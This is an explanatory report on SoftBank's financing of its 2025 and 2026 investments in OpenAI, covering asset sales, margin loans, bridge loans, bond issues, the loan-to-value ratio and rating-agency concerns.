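In October SoftBank sold its whole stake in the chipmaker Nvidia for $5.83 billion, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). SoftBank's cash flow summary shows only $3.5 billion because it excludes shares held by SB Northstar, an asset management subsidiary in which Son has a one-third interest.

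SoftBank also had a margin loan secured by Arm shares. In November it raised the limit from $13.5 billion to $20 billion, with 33 financial institutions taking part. It had used $8.5 billion by then and drew the remaining $11.5 billion in December, according to Analytics Insight's *SoftBank Returns to Profit in Q4 as OpenAI Valuation Boosts Investment Gains*. The full loan was about 15% of the value of SoftBank's Arm shares at the end of September, which was $130.6 billion. SoftBank borrowed roughly ¥0.4 trillion ($2.6 billion) more against shares in its telecoms subsidiary, SoftBank Corp.

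IFR put the additional margin loans at $9.1 billion, but these two amounts add up to $14.1 billion. IFR probably counted the $6.5 billion increase in the Arm loan's limit instead of the $11.5 billion that SoftBank drew.

SoftBank also sold bonds. Between April and July 2025 it raised ¥620 billion from about 123,000 individual investors in Japan and the equivalent of $4.2 billion from institutions abroad. In September and October it sold ¥200 billion of hybrid bonds in Japan and $2.9 billion abroad. Hybrid bonds rank below ordinary debt and run for decades, so SoftBank counts half of their value as equity. They are expensive for the issuer. The dollar notes, due in 2061 and 2065, started at interest rates of 7.625% and 8.25%, according to SoftBank Group's *Issuance of Foreign Currency-denominated Hybrid Notes*.

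### Which money went to OpenAI

The Nvidia sale is the funding source most clearly linked to OpenAI, because Jiji Press reported that SoftBank planned to invest some of the proceeds in the company. In its November presentation, SoftBank Group did not match the other funds to particular investments. It compared $36 billion of fundraising since April with $39.1 billion of planned and completed investments, which included the Ampere acquisition as well as OpenAI. About $6 billion of the new money replaced older bonds.

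Between July and September, SoftBank also spent $3.8 billion on the final instalments for Arm shares it had bought from its first Vision Fund, and $2 billion on shares in the chipmaker Intel. SoftBank's sales of T-Mobile shares in those months could have paid for either purchase.

SoftBank drew the last $11.5 billion of the Arm loan in the same month that it paid OpenAI for the second closing. That draw, the Nvidia sale, the increased borrowing against SoftBank Corp. shares and about $3.5 billion of T-Mobile share sales brought in about $23.4 billion between October and December, slightly more than the payment. SoftBank could have covered the payment from these sources alone, although it also used its cash for other things.

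### The effect on SoftBank's debt ratio

SoftBank's main measure of its debt is its loan-to-value ratio, which is its adjusted net debt divided by the value of its holdings. Its policy is to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and below 35% in an emergency. It also aims to hold enough cash to cover the next two years of bond redemptions.

The ratio rose from 16.5% at the end of September 2025 to 20.6% at the end of December, according to Argaam's *SoftBank posts fourth straight quarterly profit*. That was its highest level since the end of 2021, and it had been as low as 7.8% in June 2024. If SoftBank's debt stayed the same, the value of its holdings would have to fall by about 18% from the December level for the ratio to reach 25%.

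The sales and margin loans kept the ratio down. If SoftBank had used ordinary debt for both the $22.5 billion payment and the $6.5 billion Ampere acquisition, the ratio would have risen to about 24.6%, based on September's asset values.

Margin loans help because SoftBank leaves them out of its debt when it calculates the ratio and subtracts the amount borrowed from the value of the pledged shares. If SoftBank borrows $10 billion against its Arm shares and spends it on OpenAI, its adjusted debt does not change. The counted value of its Arm stake falls by $10 billion, and its OpenAI stake grows by the same amount. The ratio therefore stays the same even though the group owes $10 billion more.

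SoftBank can defend this method because the lenders can claim the pledged shares but not its other assets. However, counting the margin loans as debt and the pledged shares at full value gives a ratio of about 20.5% for September 2025, instead of 16.5%. By December, the loans had grown from ¥2.1 trillion to ¥4.3 trillion. If SoftBank's holdings were still worth about ¥40 trillion, as in September, the ratio calculated this way would have been about 28%.

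### The February 2026 commitment

On 27 February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion through Vision Fund 2, in three tranches of $10 billion each. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out the main terms.

| | March 2025 agreement | February 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank's own investment | $30 billion after syndication | $30 billion |
| Pre-money valuation | $260 billion | $730 billion |
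| Payments | April and December 2025 | 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026 |
| Main condition | Recapitalisation, for the full second payment | Customary closing conditions |
| Possible change of date | Deadline could move to early 2026 | Later tranches could move forward if OpenAI listed |
| Securities | Convertible interest rights, later preferred shares | Preferred shares |

The new price was 2.8 times the old one. SoftBank expected its stake to rise from about 11% to about 13%. A rough estimate from these rounded percentages is that OpenAI was raising about $120 billion in the whole round and would be worth about $850 billion afterwards. At that valuation, the new $30 billion bought about 3.5% of OpenAI, compared with 10% for the same amount under the 2025 agreement.

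SoftBank also had less protection than in 2025, when it could have cut its second payment if OpenAI had failed to recapitalise. OpenAI had since recapitalised, and the published terms of the new agreement include no similar reduction. The price was again the same for every payment, so SoftBank would gain if OpenAI's value rose before October but would have to overpay if it fell.

If OpenAI had listed on the stock market, SoftBank might have had to make the second and third payments earlier. It would probably have needed the money before it could sell any of its OpenAI shares, because existing investors usually have to wait several months after a listing to sell.

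### The $40 billion bridge facility

SoftBank said from the start that it would use bridge loans first and replace them over time. On 27 March it signed a $40 billion facility with JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Mizuho Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and MUFG Bank, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The loan was unsecured and due on 25 March 2027. The Next Web's *SoftBank secures $40B bridge loan to fund its OpenAI bet* (2026) reported that it was the largest dollar loan in SoftBank's history.

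SoftBank paid the first two tranches on time. It borrowed $10 billion from the facility on 1 April (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026) and another $10 billion on 1 July (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026).

By September, however, SoftBank had drawn $30 billion. It most likely used the extra $10 billion to repay the April 2025 bridge loans, in line with 9fin's earlier report. SoftBank could also use the facility for general corporate purposes, and the extra money did not pay for the third tranche, which was not due until October.

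SoftBank began repaying the new bridge loan almost immediately. In April it sold $1.5 billion and €1.75 billion of senior notes, according to Newswav's *SoftBank raises $1.5 billion, 1.75 billion euros with bond sale*. It planned to use the proceeds partly to repay the loan and partly to redeem older notes.

On 9 September SoftBank announced that on 15 September, six months early, it would repay the $25.9 billion it still owed under the facility. That figure, from SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026), means that SoftBank had already repaid $4.1 billion. The April notes raised only about $3.5 billion, so at least half a billion dollars of that earlier repayment must have come from elsewhere.

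### What replaced the bridge loan

SoftBank did not name the source of the $25.9 billion in its announcement, but it had just raised two large sums. About 20 banks had agreed to lend it $11.87 billion for two years, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026).

On 4 September, SoftBank had also set the terms of a ¥1 trillion ($6.3 billion) bond for individual investors. The seven-year bond paid 4.75%, the highest rate on the company's regular corporate bonds in 17 years (Seo, 2026, *SoftBank Group Corp. Issues Japan's Largest-Ever Corporate Bond*). About ¥400 billion was for refinancing bonds that matured the same month, according to the Free Press Journal. That left roughly $3.8 billion for other uses.

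Even if SoftBank used the whole bank loan and all of that $3.8 billion, it would have covered only $15.7 billion of the repayment. The other $10.2 billion must have come from cash, asset sales or other borrowing. Some of it may have come from two smaller retail bonds, which had raised ¥418 billion in April and ¥260 billion in June.

The third tranche was due two weeks after the repayment. According to KSL's *SoftBank issues $11.1 billion in bonds in OpenAI financing push*, SoftBank funded it with $11.1 billion of dollar and euro notes, which a filing disclosed on 24 September. IT之家's *软银完成对OpenAI最后一笔投资，300亿美元承诺全部到位* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, cited Reuters as calling the note sale the largest high-yield corporate bond sale ever.

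Investors demanded noticeably higher interest than they had in April:

| Notes | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar, 3 to 3.5 years | 7.625% | 8.625% |
| Dollar, 5 to 5.5 years | 8.25% | 9.25% |
| Euro, 4 years | 6.375% | 7.125% |
| Euro, 6 years | 7.0% | 8.0% |

SoftBank also sold $4.5 billion of 7.5-year notes at 9.75%. Interest on the September notes is slightly over $1 billion a year. The higher rates do not necessarily mean that investors trusted SoftBank less, since market rates may have risen and the September sale was about three times as large.

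SoftBank completed the third tranche on 1 October. Its November results list all three payments on their original dates, according to the Chinese report *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (财闻, 2026). By then, SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13%.

### The credit debate

In November 2025 the rating agency S&P had a stable outlook on SoftBank's BB+ rating, which is one step below investment grade. By March 2026 S&P had lowered its outlook to negative, meaning a downgrade had become more likely. The Next Web reported that the pace and scale of Son's investment in OpenAI were making rating agencies nervous.

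SoftBank was borrowing money with fixed repayment dates to buy shares it could not easily sell. It can sell T-Mobile shares within days, but OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. SoftBank could look for a private buyer or borrow against the shares, and in November 2025 it included "proactive use of unlisted shares" among its funding methods. Both options depend on what a buyer or lender thinks OpenAI is worth.

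In its defence, SoftBank said the 2026 investment did not change its financial policy. The ratio was 20.6% at the end of 2025, still within the policy's limit. SoftBank also had large listed holdings and, in September 2025, ¥4.2 trillion of cash and unused borrowing capacity, compared with ¥1.8 trillion of bonds due over the next two years.

The cash rule reassures bondholders, but it does not cover bank loans. SoftBank's cash position had fallen from ¥3.5 trillion to ¥2.3 trillion by its August 2026 results, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary*. That was probably enough to satisfy the rule, but much less than the ¥4.0 trillion SoftBank still owed under the bridge facility in September. It needed new borrowing or asset sales to repay the banks, which it did well before the deadline.

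Listed shares made up 69% of the value of SoftBank's holdings in September 2025, down from 75% in March. Arm accounted for about two-thirds of that listed value, even after deducting the margin loan. Like OpenAI's valuation, Arm's share price depends heavily on expectations for AI, so the two could fall at the same time. Seo named the value of OpenAI and Arm as the main risk to repayment of the retail bond.

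SoftBank also told investors in November 2025 that "the pace of investment can be swiftly adjusted" in turbulent markets. Three months later, it agreed to pay OpenAI $30 billion on fixed dates, and the published terms include no right to delay the payments.

SoftBank was able to raise the money it needed. It met every payment date and replaced the bridge loan with longer-term debt. The critics' stronger argument is about the cost of borrowing. SoftBank's interest expenses reached ¥418 billion in the nine months to December 2025, about 26% more than a year earlier, and most of the 2026 borrowing came after that.

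### The stake in late 2026

SoftBank lost ¥1.12 trillion ($7.1 billion) between July and September 2026, while analysts had expected a profit of ¥129 billion, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026). In *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (2026), Kageyama attributed the loss to worries about AI investments. SoftBank's shares had fallen by about a third in a year, although they rose nearly 14% on the day of the results, before their release.

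At the price of the February round, SoftBank's completed stake would be worth about $110 billion, $46 billion more than it cost. But the later purchases sharply raised the average price SoftBank paid. Its break-even valuation for OpenAI rose from about $318 billion at the end of 2025 to about $497 billion, close to OpenAI's actual valuation in October 2025. Each $100 billion change in OpenAI's valuation now changes the value of the stake by about $13 billion.

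An OpenAI listing would give SoftBank a public market in which to sell its shares or borrow against them. CBS News reported that OpenAI had filed for one confidentially earlier in 2026. The listing did not come in time to bring forward either of SoftBank's later payments. Around the start of October, OpenAI was still looking for private money, and IT之家 cited a Bloomberg report that it was seeking at least $30 billion in a new round.
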